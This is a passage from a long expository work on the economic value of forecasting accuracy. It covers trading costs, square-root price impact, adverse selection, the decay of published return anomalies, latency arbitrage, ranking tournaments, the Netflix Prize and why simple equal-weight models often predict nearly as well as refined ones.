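Zuckerman puts Medallion's size at about $10 billion in its later years. Renaissance limits the fund's size by paying out profits, because larger trades would move prices too far. If $10 billion had kept growing at 66% a year, it would have become about $1.6 trillion within a decade. Medallion has produced billions of dollars a year from a roughly fixed amount of capital, but unlike Kelly's gambler, its owners could not reinvest all their winnings at the same rate.

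## How much of an edge survives fees, rivals and price movements?

The growth rates for repeated bets are for a bettor who can trade at the market's own probability, but she usually has to pay more. When the market probability of an event is 50%, a contract that pays a dollar if she is right might cost 52 cents whichever side she takes, because the exchange charges a fee and dealers sell for slightly more than they pay.

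This leaves the 60/40 forecaster with an edge of eight points instead of ten. She earns less on each dollar she stakes and stakes less, 16.7% of her wealth instead of 20%, so her growth rate falls by more than a third. For small edges, the fraction of growth that remains after costs is about (1 − c/e)², where e is the edge before costs and c is the cost.

| Correct probability | Growth per bet at 50 cents | Growth per bet at 52 cents | Share that survives |
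|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02% | no bet | 0% |
| 53% | 0.18% | 0.02% | 11% |
| 55% | 0.50% | 0.18% | 36% |
| 60% | 2.01% | 1.29% | 64% |
| 70% | 8.23% | 6.71% | 82% |

Someone who correctly puts the probability at 51% has no profitable bet left. One side of the contract is worth 51 cents and the other 49, but each costs 52. Doing nothing is now best at any probability from 48% to 52%, so trading costs have turned her from what De Lara and Gossner call a flexible user into a confident one.

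Costs also reduce growth more for some forecasters than for others with the same Brier score. Among forecasters who each improve their score by 0.01, paying 52 cents instead of 50 cuts growth by 36% for one who makes ten-point corrections on every question, 18% for one who makes twenty-point corrections on a quarter of them, and 6% for one who is certain about one question in 25.

### Price impact and capacity

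A large order makes trading more expensive still. It uses up the cheapest offers first, so the price rises as the trader buys. On average, this price impact roughly follows a square-root rule:

price change = k × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the number of shares she buys, V is the number traded in a day, σ is the stock's daily volatility and k is a constant, often a little below 1. If the volatility is 2% and k is 0.84, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.17%. Buying four times as much only doubles the increase.

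The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Tokyo. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019 to estimate the exponent for each liquid stock. The average was 0.489, close to the 0.5 of an exact square root, and chance could explain most of the variation between stocks. The constant k averaged 0.84. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), also using Tokyo data, finds the same pattern in the small orders that make up a large one. It argues that the impact is mechanical, meaning that trades move the price whatever the trader knows.

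*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted much better than a straight line. The data were anonymous, so the grouping of small trades into large orders was a guess. The estimate of k fell from 0.69 to 0.34 after a correction for bias.

The rule limits how much an investor can earn from a forecast. Suppose she correctly expects the stock to rise by 0.2%, and $500 million of it changes hands each day. She earns the most by buying until her own orders have pushed the price up by 0.2%, which takes about $7 million. If the price follows the square-root rule while she buys, she pays on average two thirds of that rise, which leaves her a profit of about $4,700 before the cost of selling. Having $7 billion to invest would not increase that profit, because buying more would raise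 her average price further, and at about $16 million she would make nothing.

If she expects a rise of only 0.1%, she should buy a quarter as much and will make half as much on each share, so her profit falls to an eighth, about $590. The highest possible profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, whereas a Kelly bettor's growth is proportional to its square. Small edges are therefore worth least to traders with the most capital, which helps explain why Medallion pays out its profits instead of growing. The highest possible profit is also proportional to 1/k², so the correction in the Apple study would raise it about fourfold.

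### Whose offers get accepted?

A trader can try to avoid these costs by posting an offer and waiting for someone to accept it. But she then risks adverse selection, which means that people accept her offer more often when they know something she doesn't.

Suppose she gives each contract in a set a 60% chance of paying out and offers to buy them at 50 cents. She is calibrated, but better-informed traders know that half of the contracts have a 75% chance and the other half a 45% chance. Those traders sell her only the bad ones. If she buys every bad contract but only a third of the good ones, her contracts pay out 52.5% of the time, and her edge shrinks from the ten points she expected to 2.5. If she could buy only a fifth of the good ones, she would have no edge.

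She can't see the problem in her forecasting record, because 60% of all the contracts, including those she failed to buy, still pay out. If she trusts that record and stakes 20% of her wealth each time, she bets four times the Kelly amount, and her wealth shrinks by about 1% per bet. A simulation that assumes every offer would have found a seller has the same flaw. To measure her real edge, she has to score her forecasts only on the trades she made.

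### Why prices can't contain all information

As traders with better information profit at others' expense, prices should come to reflect more of what they know, and their advantage should shrink. Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't reflect all of it if information is costly.

In their model, each trader either pays for information about an asset's future return or learns about it only from the price. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price and reveals part of what they know. The others can't infer the news exactly from the price, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. As more traders pay for information, the price becomes more accurate and each of them gains less. Traders stop buying information when the informed are no better off, after paying for it, than the uninformed.

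If prices were perfectly accurate, nobody would have a reason to pay for information. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and the first trader to buy some would profit. So prices have to stay inaccurate enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

In the model, the squared error of a forecast based on the price alone is, on average, e^(2ac) times that of an informed trader's forecast, where c is the cost of the information and a is the trader's risk aversion per dollar. Suppose research costs 0.5% of a trader's wealth and her risk aversion is 3, measured as in Campbell and Thompson's example. Then 2ac is 0.03, so the average squared error of the price-based forecast is about 3% larger than hers. If research cost a tenth as much, the gap would be about 0.3%.

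Competition should therefore produce a small gain in accuracy over the market price, and in this model that gain only covers the cost of the information. To do better, a forecaster must get the information more cheaply than her rivals or have information they can't buy. More precise information doesn't necessarily attract more buyers, because other traders can learn part of the improvement from the price for free. More random trading attracts just enough additional informed traders to keep the price as accurate as before.

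For simplicity, the model assumes that all traders have the same abilities and can buy the same information. It also suggests that even an accurate forecaster may find few people to bet against, because traders have little reason to trade with one another when almost everyone has the same information.

### What happens after researchers publish a pattern?

We can test how quickly rivals remove an edge by looking at academic research, because a paper's publication date shows when a pattern became widely available. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. For each variable, they simulated buying the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the 20% with the lowest.

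These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the periods the original researchers had studied. McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's later returns with its returns in that original period. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck or selective reporting, because some investors may have read the papers early and traded on them. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research.

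Other evidence fits that explanation. Trading in the affected stocks rose after publication, and returns fell less where exploiting the pattern was costly or risky. The returns on a published predictor also became more correlated with those on other published predictors, so an investor who used many of them would have lost breadth as well as skill.

Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for any that seemed to predict returns, without regard to economic theory. They matched the successful ratios with published predictors and compared their returns after the original sample periods ended. The published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the computer's finds kept 51%. Because the computer's finds faded about as much, publication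 may not be the main cause. The comparison doesn't rule it out, though, because the search often rediscovered the same themes as the academic papers, so investors who traded on the papers would have weakened both.

Timing may matter more than publication. Chen and his co-authors took the kinds of ratio that had worked best up to 1980 and found that the returns from using them did not decline on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 were 40% as large as before 1981. Other researchers have attributed the later decline to the internet, which made information and trading cheaper. But McLean and Pontiff still found an effect of publication after allowing for a general trend over time.

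Investors may not be able to earn even the surviving half. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) notes that published patterns still earn substantial returns before costs, and lists trading costs among the usual explanations for why these returns persist. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov (2023) subtracted the gap between buying and selling prices for 204 patterns, and adjusted for the decline after publication and for modern trading conditions. The average pattern then earned 0.04% a month, and the strongest at most 0.10%. Those figures leave out price impact and the fees for borrowing stocks to bet against them. The borrowing fees alone average 0.10% to 0.20% a month, which is more than the average pattern's profit.

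### Racing to use public news

Some profits survive even though every competitor has the same information. When the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago, many related prices around the world are briefly out of date. In latency arbitrage, traders race to buy or sell at the old prices before the people who posted them can cancel, and the profit goes to whoever reaches the exchange first.

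Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame the race for speed on the design of exchanges, which process orders continuously and one at a time. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had equally fast equipment, one order would still be first in the queue. Firms therefore keep paying for faster links and computers, and anyone who posts prices has to charge more to cover losses from these races. The paper proposes collecting orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and filling them together at a single price. Being a few millionths of a second faster would then usually gain a firm nothing, and firms would have to compete on price.

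*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary trading data, these records include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show who lost each race to act first. There were about 537 races a day for each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, or roughly one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

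The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money. But races made up 22% of trading volume in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how a race is defined. It is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, though it leaves out currencies, bonds and other markets where similar races take place.

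Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the offers accepted in races but had posted only 42% of those offers, so much of the profit came from slower traders. Because of this adverse selection on a very short timescale, traders who posted prices lost money on average in races, but they made a modest profit on their other trades.

### Private gain and social value

The winners' $5 billion gain is very different from the value of their speed to society, because a stock price that becomes correct a few millionths of a second earlier is unlikely to change any decision about what to build or whom to employ. Other investors pay for the winners' profits, at a cost that Aquilina and colleagues put at about £50 for every £1 million traded outside races. They estimate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper. Most households would not notice a cost this small, but large investors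 would. The money that firms spend on cables, microwave links and engineers to win the races is a further loss, because it only changes who gets the profit.

Better forecasts create more social value when they improve decisions outside the market. When the 60/40 forecast helps someone decide whether to buy protection against a loss, he can save money without anyone else losing it. If a bettor uses the same forecast to buy a contract at 50 cents, her expected gain of ten cents is the seller's expected loss. Society gains from her bet only if the price she helped to correct leads someone to make a better decision.

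Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether society benefits from more accurate prices. Where it does, a forecast's social value can outlast its private profit. If mispricing caused the patterns that McLean and Pontiff studied, investors who traded on those patterns lost much of their advantage after publication because prices had become more accurate. Companies that sell new shares, and savers who buy them without doing any research, then get a fairer price.

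## What does a small edge buy when only the top ranks are paid?

In speed races on stock exchanges, the fastest trader takes the whole profit, even if a rival is only a few millionths of a second slower. Forecasting tournaments, data-science competitions and some job markets also pay by rank, so the value of a small edge depends on how often it puts someone ahead of everyone else.

### A contest of skill and luck

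Suppose each contestant's score is her skill plus luck, where luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only the best score wins. Among 1,000 equally skilled entrants, each has a 0.10% chance. If one of them becomes more skilled by a tenth of a standard deviation, her chance rises to 0.14%, a gain of about 38%.

The gain is this large because only extreme scores win. The best of 1,000 equally skilled entrants scores, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The height of a normal curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so someone with an advantage of d standard deviations is e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely as a rival to score x. Near the average, a small advantage makes almost no difference, but at 3.24, an entrant with an advantage of 0.1 is 1.38 times as likely as a rival to reach that score. For small advantages, the proportional gain is roughly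 d times the expected maximum of the field, which grows slowly with the number of entrants.

| Entrants | Expected best score | Chance with no advantage | Chance with an advantage of 0.1 | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 50% | 52.8% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% | 11.6% | 16% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1% | 1.28% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% | 0.14% | 38% |

She still loses more than 99.8% of the time against 999 rivals. If she entered one such contest a week, she would wait an average of 14 years for a win, compared with 19 years without her advantage. With a prize of $1 million, her advantage is worth about $380 per contest. Even an advantage of a full standard deviation would give her only a 1.7% chance of winning.

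A small advantage raises the chance of a prize by a smaller proportion when the prize money is spread over more ranks. If the top 100 of the 1,000 entrants win equal prizes, her chance of a prize rises from 10% to 11.9%, a relative gain of 19%.

### Why the most accurate forecaster may not win

This model assumes that luck affects everyone's score to the same degree, but in a forecasting tournament, how much luck matters depends on the contestant's forecasts. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while bolder forecasters can do much better or much worse.

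*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 yes/no questions and 300 contestants. The true probabilities were 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each. Contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a typical error of ten points would forecast either 35% or 55% when the true probability was 45%, with the direction of the error chosen at random and independently for each question. The contestant with the lowest total Brier score won.

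In head-to-head comparisons, a forecaster whose typical error was five points smaller than a rival's won about three quarters of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and a few happen to err towards the actual outcome on most questions. Aldous illustrates this with a simpler tournament in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so she has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

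The same example shows roughly where the winner should rank in accuracy. A contestant whose forecasts are off by e in random directions expects a score of 25 + 100e², with a standard deviation of 10e. If her luck is z standard deviations better than average, she scores 25 + 100e² − 10ez, which is lowest when e = z/20. In a field of 300, a few people will have luck two to three standard deviations better than average, and with that much luck, the lowest scores go to people with errors of 10 to 15 points. If errors range evenly from zero to 30 points, people with errors of that size rank between about 100th and 150th in accuracy.

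The paradox weakens when nobody is close to the truth. When Aldous changed the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, though the winners were still less concentrated among the very best than one would expect. He also warns that his simulated errors are independent, while real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. With shared errors, fewer contestants would stray far enough from the others to win by luck. Luck also can't explain why superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years, although the organisers had put them into elite teams, which may have helped.

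A real tournament can be too short to identify its best forecaster. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes a contest in his mathematics department on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He beat the runner-up, who had copied probabilities from the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002 on a three-outcome version of the Brier score. By his rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

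### A prize for first place rewards exaggeration

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only if contestants care about their expected score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who also want to beat one another. They find that these forecasters should typically exaggerate, moving their stated probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

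Suppose a contestant is 0.15 behind the leader with one question left, and both correctly believe the event has a 60% chance. If both forecast 60%, she is certain to lose. If she forecasts 100% and the event happens, she scores 0 and the leader scores 0.16, so she wins by 0.01. Exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score on that question from 0.24 to 0.40 but raises her chance of winning from zero to 60%.

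A leader has the opposite incentive. When MacKay was ahead with a few matches left, he gave more cautious probabilities than he believed, to make sure he couldn't lose. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that the best forecaster can gain from this kind of hedging no matter how many events there are. It also shows that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's ability and the outcomes.

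Organisers can stop contestants from reacting to the standings by collecting every forecast before the first event, but contestants still have an incentive to exaggerate. In Aldous's simpler tournament, a contestant who knows that every event has a 50% chance can't win by saying so if the best score in a large field is likely to be about 23. If she says 65% or 35% at random, she has about a 0.2% chance of beating 23.

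Jens Witkowski and his co-authors prove in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that no deterministic rule for choosing a single winner makes honest forecasting the best strategy in every case. They propose a lottery called ELF, in which a better score raises a contestant's chance of winning. With two forecasters and one event, the one with the better score gets a 50% chance plus half the difference between their scores, and the other gets the rest. Since a forecaster's chance of winning rises linearly as her Brier score falls, she maximises it by reporting what she believes.

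But the lottery adds a lot of luck. Against a rival who always says 50%, the 60/40 forecaster has an average advantage of 0.01, so she wins 50.5% of the time. A second version, I-ELF, holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, it almost certainly picks the most accurate forecaster, and it rewards honesty as long as information about one event doesn't change beliefs about the others. But over 100 events, the 60/40 forecaster would beat the same rival only about 54% of the time under I-ELF, compared with about 84% if the better score won. She would need about 10,000 events to reach 84% under I-ELF.

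An organiser who doesn't need a single winner can avoid the problem by paying each contestant a fixed sum minus an amount proportional to her Brier score, so that a small gain in accuracy earns a small amount of money.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented DVDs by post and recommended films by predicting how many stars, from one to five, each customer would give them. That October it released more than 100 million past ratings and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict hidden ratings with a root mean squared error 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. Koren and Bell's *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* gives Cinematch's error as 0.9514 stars and the target as 0.8563. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports that Cinematch was only about 9.5% better than predicting every film's average rating. Contestants therefore had to roughly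 double Cinematch's lead over that simple method.

Teams had to predict 2.8 million ratings and could submit one entry a day, as Caltech's magazine explains in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Netflix split these ratings at random into two sets. A public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set, and Netflix kept the other to decide the winner, so that nobody could win by tuning entries to the leaderboard.

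A team called BellKor reached an 8.43% improvement in the first year, but the remaining 1.57 percentage points took almost two more years. When the best entry had reached 9.12%, a post on a machine-learning blog, *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize*, called the goal "painfully distant". *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how BellKor eventually merged with two rivals. The combined team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed 10% in June 2009, which gave everyone else 30 days to do better.

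Many of the other teams merged into The Ensemble and took a narrow lead on the public leaderboard on the last day. On the ratings that decided the prize, both finalists had an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million because it submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

The contest measured errors on all ratings, but customers see only the few films at the top of their list. In 2008 Yehuda Koren, a member of BellKor, tested how lower errors affected these recommendations. He took 384,573 cases in which a customer had given a film five stars, mixed each film with 1,000 random ones, and ranked all 1,001 by the rating predicted for that customer.

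| Method | Root mean squared error | Five-star film ranked first | Ranked in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.053 | about 2% | 5.0% |
| Standard comparison of similar films | 0.941 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Improved comparison of similar films | 0.911 | about 4.3% | 10.7% |
| Hidden features of films and customers | 0.903 | about 4.3% | 11.5% |
| Koren's combined method | 0.887 | 6.7% | 15.7% |

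The combined method's error was less than 2% lower than that of the method above it in the table, but it ranked the five-star film first about one and a half times as often. This resembles the contest among 1,000 entrants, because a film has to beat 1,000 others to come first, and a slight improvement in its predicted rating matters most at the top of the ranking.

However, a lower error doesn't always produce better recommendations. *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, which Koren wrote with Paolo Cremonesi and Roberto Turrin in 2010, reports that reductions in root mean squared error often didn't improve the top of the list. A simple method that recommended the same films to everyone beat some common personalised ones. A likely reason, given in a post at Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, is that the measure penalises errors on films a customer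 would never want to see as heavily as errors on great ones.

Netflix never used the complete winning system. In a 2012 blog post quoted by FlowingData (2012), the company said the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". By then it also streamed films, so it could see what customers watched and relied less on star ratings. Some of the measured accuracy would also have been hard to reproduce in practice. *Discussing the Netflix Prize* (2009) points out that many entries used the date a customer rated a film, which a live system can't know in advance.

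Netflix adopted two methods from BellKor's first-year contest entry. Together they had an error of about 0.88 stars, so Netflix got roughly three quarters of the 10% improvement from a small part of the work. Reducing the error by the last few hundredths of a star was worth $1 million to the winners because of the prize rules, but it was apparently worth less to Netflix than the cost of installation.

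### Superstar pay

Markets can create similar rewards without a formal prize. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why small differences in talent can bring large differences in income. Buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and technology such as recording lets the best performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost.

Forecasts are as easy to copy as recordings. Suppose 1,000 companies would each save $5,000 a year by using forecaster A, or $4,500 by using forecaster B, and gain nothing from having both. (These would be the average savings from accuracy gains of 0.010 and 0.009 on one decision a year with $1 million at risk.) Even if B gives her forecasts away, A can charge each company almost $500 a year. A then earns nearly $500,000 a year and B earns nothing, although B's forecasts are 90% as valuable.

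Companies often gain from using weaker forecasters alongside the best one because, unlike singers' performances, forecasts can be averaged. If ten forecasters are each typically off by ten points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only about three. Benter profited from combining his model with the public odds, and the Netflix finalists blended hundreds of models. Buyers have a reason to keep paying weaker forecasters when they add information that the best one lacks.

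Rosen's account also assumes that buyers can recognise quality. If A's and B's forecasts typically differ by ten points, MacKay's formula implies that a company might need 40,000 questions before A's lead of 0.001 was two standard errors above zero. Until then, B could easily have the better record and earn the star's income.

In the contest model, a buyer may learn little about an entrant's skill from a first-place finish. Suppose skill varies among the 1,000 entrants, with a standard deviation one tenth as large as that of luck. The winner scores about 3.26 standard deviations of luck above the average, and skill contributes only 0.03 of those standard deviations on average. The typical winner is more skilled than only 63% of the field. If the contest had 100 times as many questions, skill and luck would vary equally, and the typical winner would be more skilled than about 99% of the field.

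## Why do simple models often predict almost as well as refined ones?

The winners of the Netflix Prize blended hundreds of methods, but Netflix got about three quarters of their improvement from just two. The same pattern appears in far simpler models. Suppose a university predicts how well applicants will do by adding up their exam scores and school grades. Equal weights will often predict almost as well as carefully estimated ones. Decision researchers use the term "flat maximum" for the region around the best model in which quite different models predict almost equally well.

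### How much accuracy do the wrong weights lose?

Suppose both predictors are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation with each other is 0.5. If the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, a forecaster who uses equal weights keeps 99.3% of the attainable correlation with the outcome. If the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, she still keeps 94.5%.

To see why, write the best weights as 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The best forecast is then

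0.5(x₁ + x₂) + d(x₁ − x₂).

The first part is the equal-weight forecast, and the second is what it leaves out. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The sum of the predictors has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1, so the two parts have variances of 0.75 and d². Equal weights therefore explain a fraction 0.75/(0.75 + d²) of the variance that the best forecast explains. Their correlation with the outcome is the best forecast's correlation multiplied by the square root of that fraction. When d is small, the loss in correlation is proportional to d². Tripling d from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the loss about eightfold, from 0.7% to 5.5%.

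The forecaster's typical error changes even less if the outcome is mostly noise. Suppose the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the best forecast correlates 0.5 with the outcome, so it explains 25% of the variance. Equal weights explain 22.3%, which raises the typical error by 1.8%. If the best forecast instead correlated 0.99 with the outcome, equal weights would make the average squared error about six times as large.

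The psychologists Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, whom Dawes credits with the term, found the same flatness in the payoffs from decisions. People can often miss the best choice by a fair amount and lose little. For example, a Kelly bettor who stakes 20% too much or too little loses only about 4% of her growth rate.

### Equal weights against experts and regression

A proper linear model is a weighted sum of predictors whose weights a statistician has chosen to predict as well as possible, usually by regression. An improper one gets its weights in some other way. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports correlations from a 1974 study that he wrote with Bernard Corrigan:

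| What they predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
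| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

For the random weights, Dawes and Corrigan decided in advance whether each predictor should count for or against, and drew only the size of its weight at random. Even these models did at least as well as the average judge. (The judges' 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from only 23 of the students.)

Equal weights beat regression for the two groups of students because regression has to estimate its weights from limited data. The grades study had ten predictors and 90 students. With 861 patients and 11 test scores, regression did much better than equal weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights.

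The number of cases regression needs to beat equal weights also depends on how unequal the best weights are. In the two-predictor example with a best correlation of 0.5, regression should overtake equal weights at about 30 cases if the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but only at about 230 if they are 0.6 and 0.4, because those weights predict only slightly better than equal ones.

Dawes also describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were correct about 74% of the time on average, and linear models about 78%. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better.

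His best-known model predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. It misclassified two couples in a sample of 42. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes the model and warns that couples should be asked how happy they are before they start counting. The correlation between the model's score and reported happiness was 0.81 in a later study that asked afterwards, compared with 0.40 in one that asked first. One woman in the later study decided to divorce after seeing her tally.

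A dean considering a linear model for admissions was unimpressed that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee's judgement. "Twice nothing is nothing," he wrote. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone should assume that the other 84% was predictable.

Equal weights can also help when there is no outcome to fit a model to. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and the city couldn't agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of injury. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each count, then weighted the counts equally. The bullet they chose this way stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. For all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at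 least as good on both counts and better on one. Any set of positive weights would therefore have led to one of those eight.

### When do equal weights fail?

The forecaster has to know whether each predictor should raise or lower the forecast. If the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4 but she subtracts the second predictor instead of adding it, she keeps only 11% of the attainable correlation. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing predictors and knowing their direction, but bad at combining the information.

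Simple models also lose less accuracy when the predictors are positively correlated, because the predictors then contain much of the same information. If the best weights for two predictors are 0.8 and 0.2, equal weights achieve 99% of the highest possible correlation with the outcome when the predictors have a correlation of 0.9, 86% when they are uncorrelated, and 69% when their correlation is −0.5.

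A weighted sum can predict well even when the true relationship isn't one, as long as a higher value of each predictor goes with a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. In the ellipse experiment, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. The sum of the three measurements still had a correlation of 0.97 with that value.

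### Is progress in classification an illusion?

The statistician David Hand extended the argument from weights to whole methods. A classifier assigns cases to groups, such as borrowers who will repay and borrowers who won't. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, picked ten standard data sets at random and compared the best error rate he could find in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method from 1936. In every data set, the old method achieved about 85% or more of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common group. Four of the ten were:

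| Task | Error when guessing the most common group | Linear method | Best method found | Linear method's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify parts of an image | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Identify a vehicle from its outline | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Guess a politician's party from votes | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Diagnose diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |

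Part of Hand's explanation is that predictors overlap. Suppose every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. One predictor explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two together explain 33%, and ten explain 45%. However many are added, they never explain more than 50%.

Hand also argues that the small remaining gain may disappear in use. A classifier learns from past cases, and the people it later assesses may differ from them. Hand tested this on personal loans from a British bank in the 1990s. A decision tree, which sorts customers through a series of yes/no questions, at first did better than the linear method, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The bank would only just have started using the model by then, because it had to wait two years to learn who repaid a two-year loan. A refined model relies on finer details of the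 old data, which Hand thinks are less likely to last than the main patterns.

Jerome Friedman, one of four researchers who replied in the same journal issue, pointed out in *Comment* (2006) that the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of Hand's data sets, and nearly six times as many on the image task. If a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman also argued that progress may not show up in error rates, because a classifier needs only to put each case on the correct side of a threshold. A method can therefore give much better probabilities without making many fewer errors. Those better probabilities are valuable to users with different decision thresholds.

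Stine (2006), in *Comment*, asked how anyone could call a small gain worthless without knowing what it was worth in money. He also constructed four predictors for which the gains increase as each is added: the first explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain all of it. The gains increase because most pairs of predictors are negatively correlated, so their errors cancel. The example shows that returns don't always diminish, but it doesn't support careful weighting, since adding the four predictors with equal weights gives the perfect forecast.

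Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, compared very small decision trees on 15 data sets. A tree that used a single feature was on average about 17 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common group, and adding a second level gained about five more. The gains varied a lot between data sets. The second level added more than the first on four of them (in one case 21 points, compared with 14) and made predictions worse on four others. Holte advises trying the simplest rule first and moving on only if it isn't good enough.

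The strongest support for Hand came from credit scoring. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, wrote that better predictions would be so valuable to lenders that competition would push them all to adopt a better technique once one of them did. Yet lenders still mostly used simple regressions. By his account, a model's oldest data are often three years old when a lender starts using it, and the lender may keep using it for another three. He sees the flat maximum as an advantage, because a lender can choose among many equally accurate models the one most likely to stay accurate if its customers change.

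Hand's *Rejoinder* (2006) concedes that modern methods are real advances and that a small gain can matter, as in medical screening. He and Friedman were largely describing different uses. Postcodes look much the same from year to year, so a lower error rate on old data should last, but borrowers change with the economy and with the lender's own advertising.

### Markets against simple models

Goel and colleagues' comparison of prediction markets with simple models also shows a flat maximum. In American football, the markets had a 3% advantage. The simple football model starts from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and adds half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins over their last 16 games. If the home team won ten of its 16 and the visitors won six, the forecast is 70.5%. The model uses no information about injuries, tactics or the weather.

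Goel and colleagues also tried polls. People recruited online and paid three cents a forecast had about the same root mean squared error as the model, though they were less well calibrated. In a contest for football enthusiasts, the average forecast was only 1% less accurate than the betting market at predicting the margin of victory.

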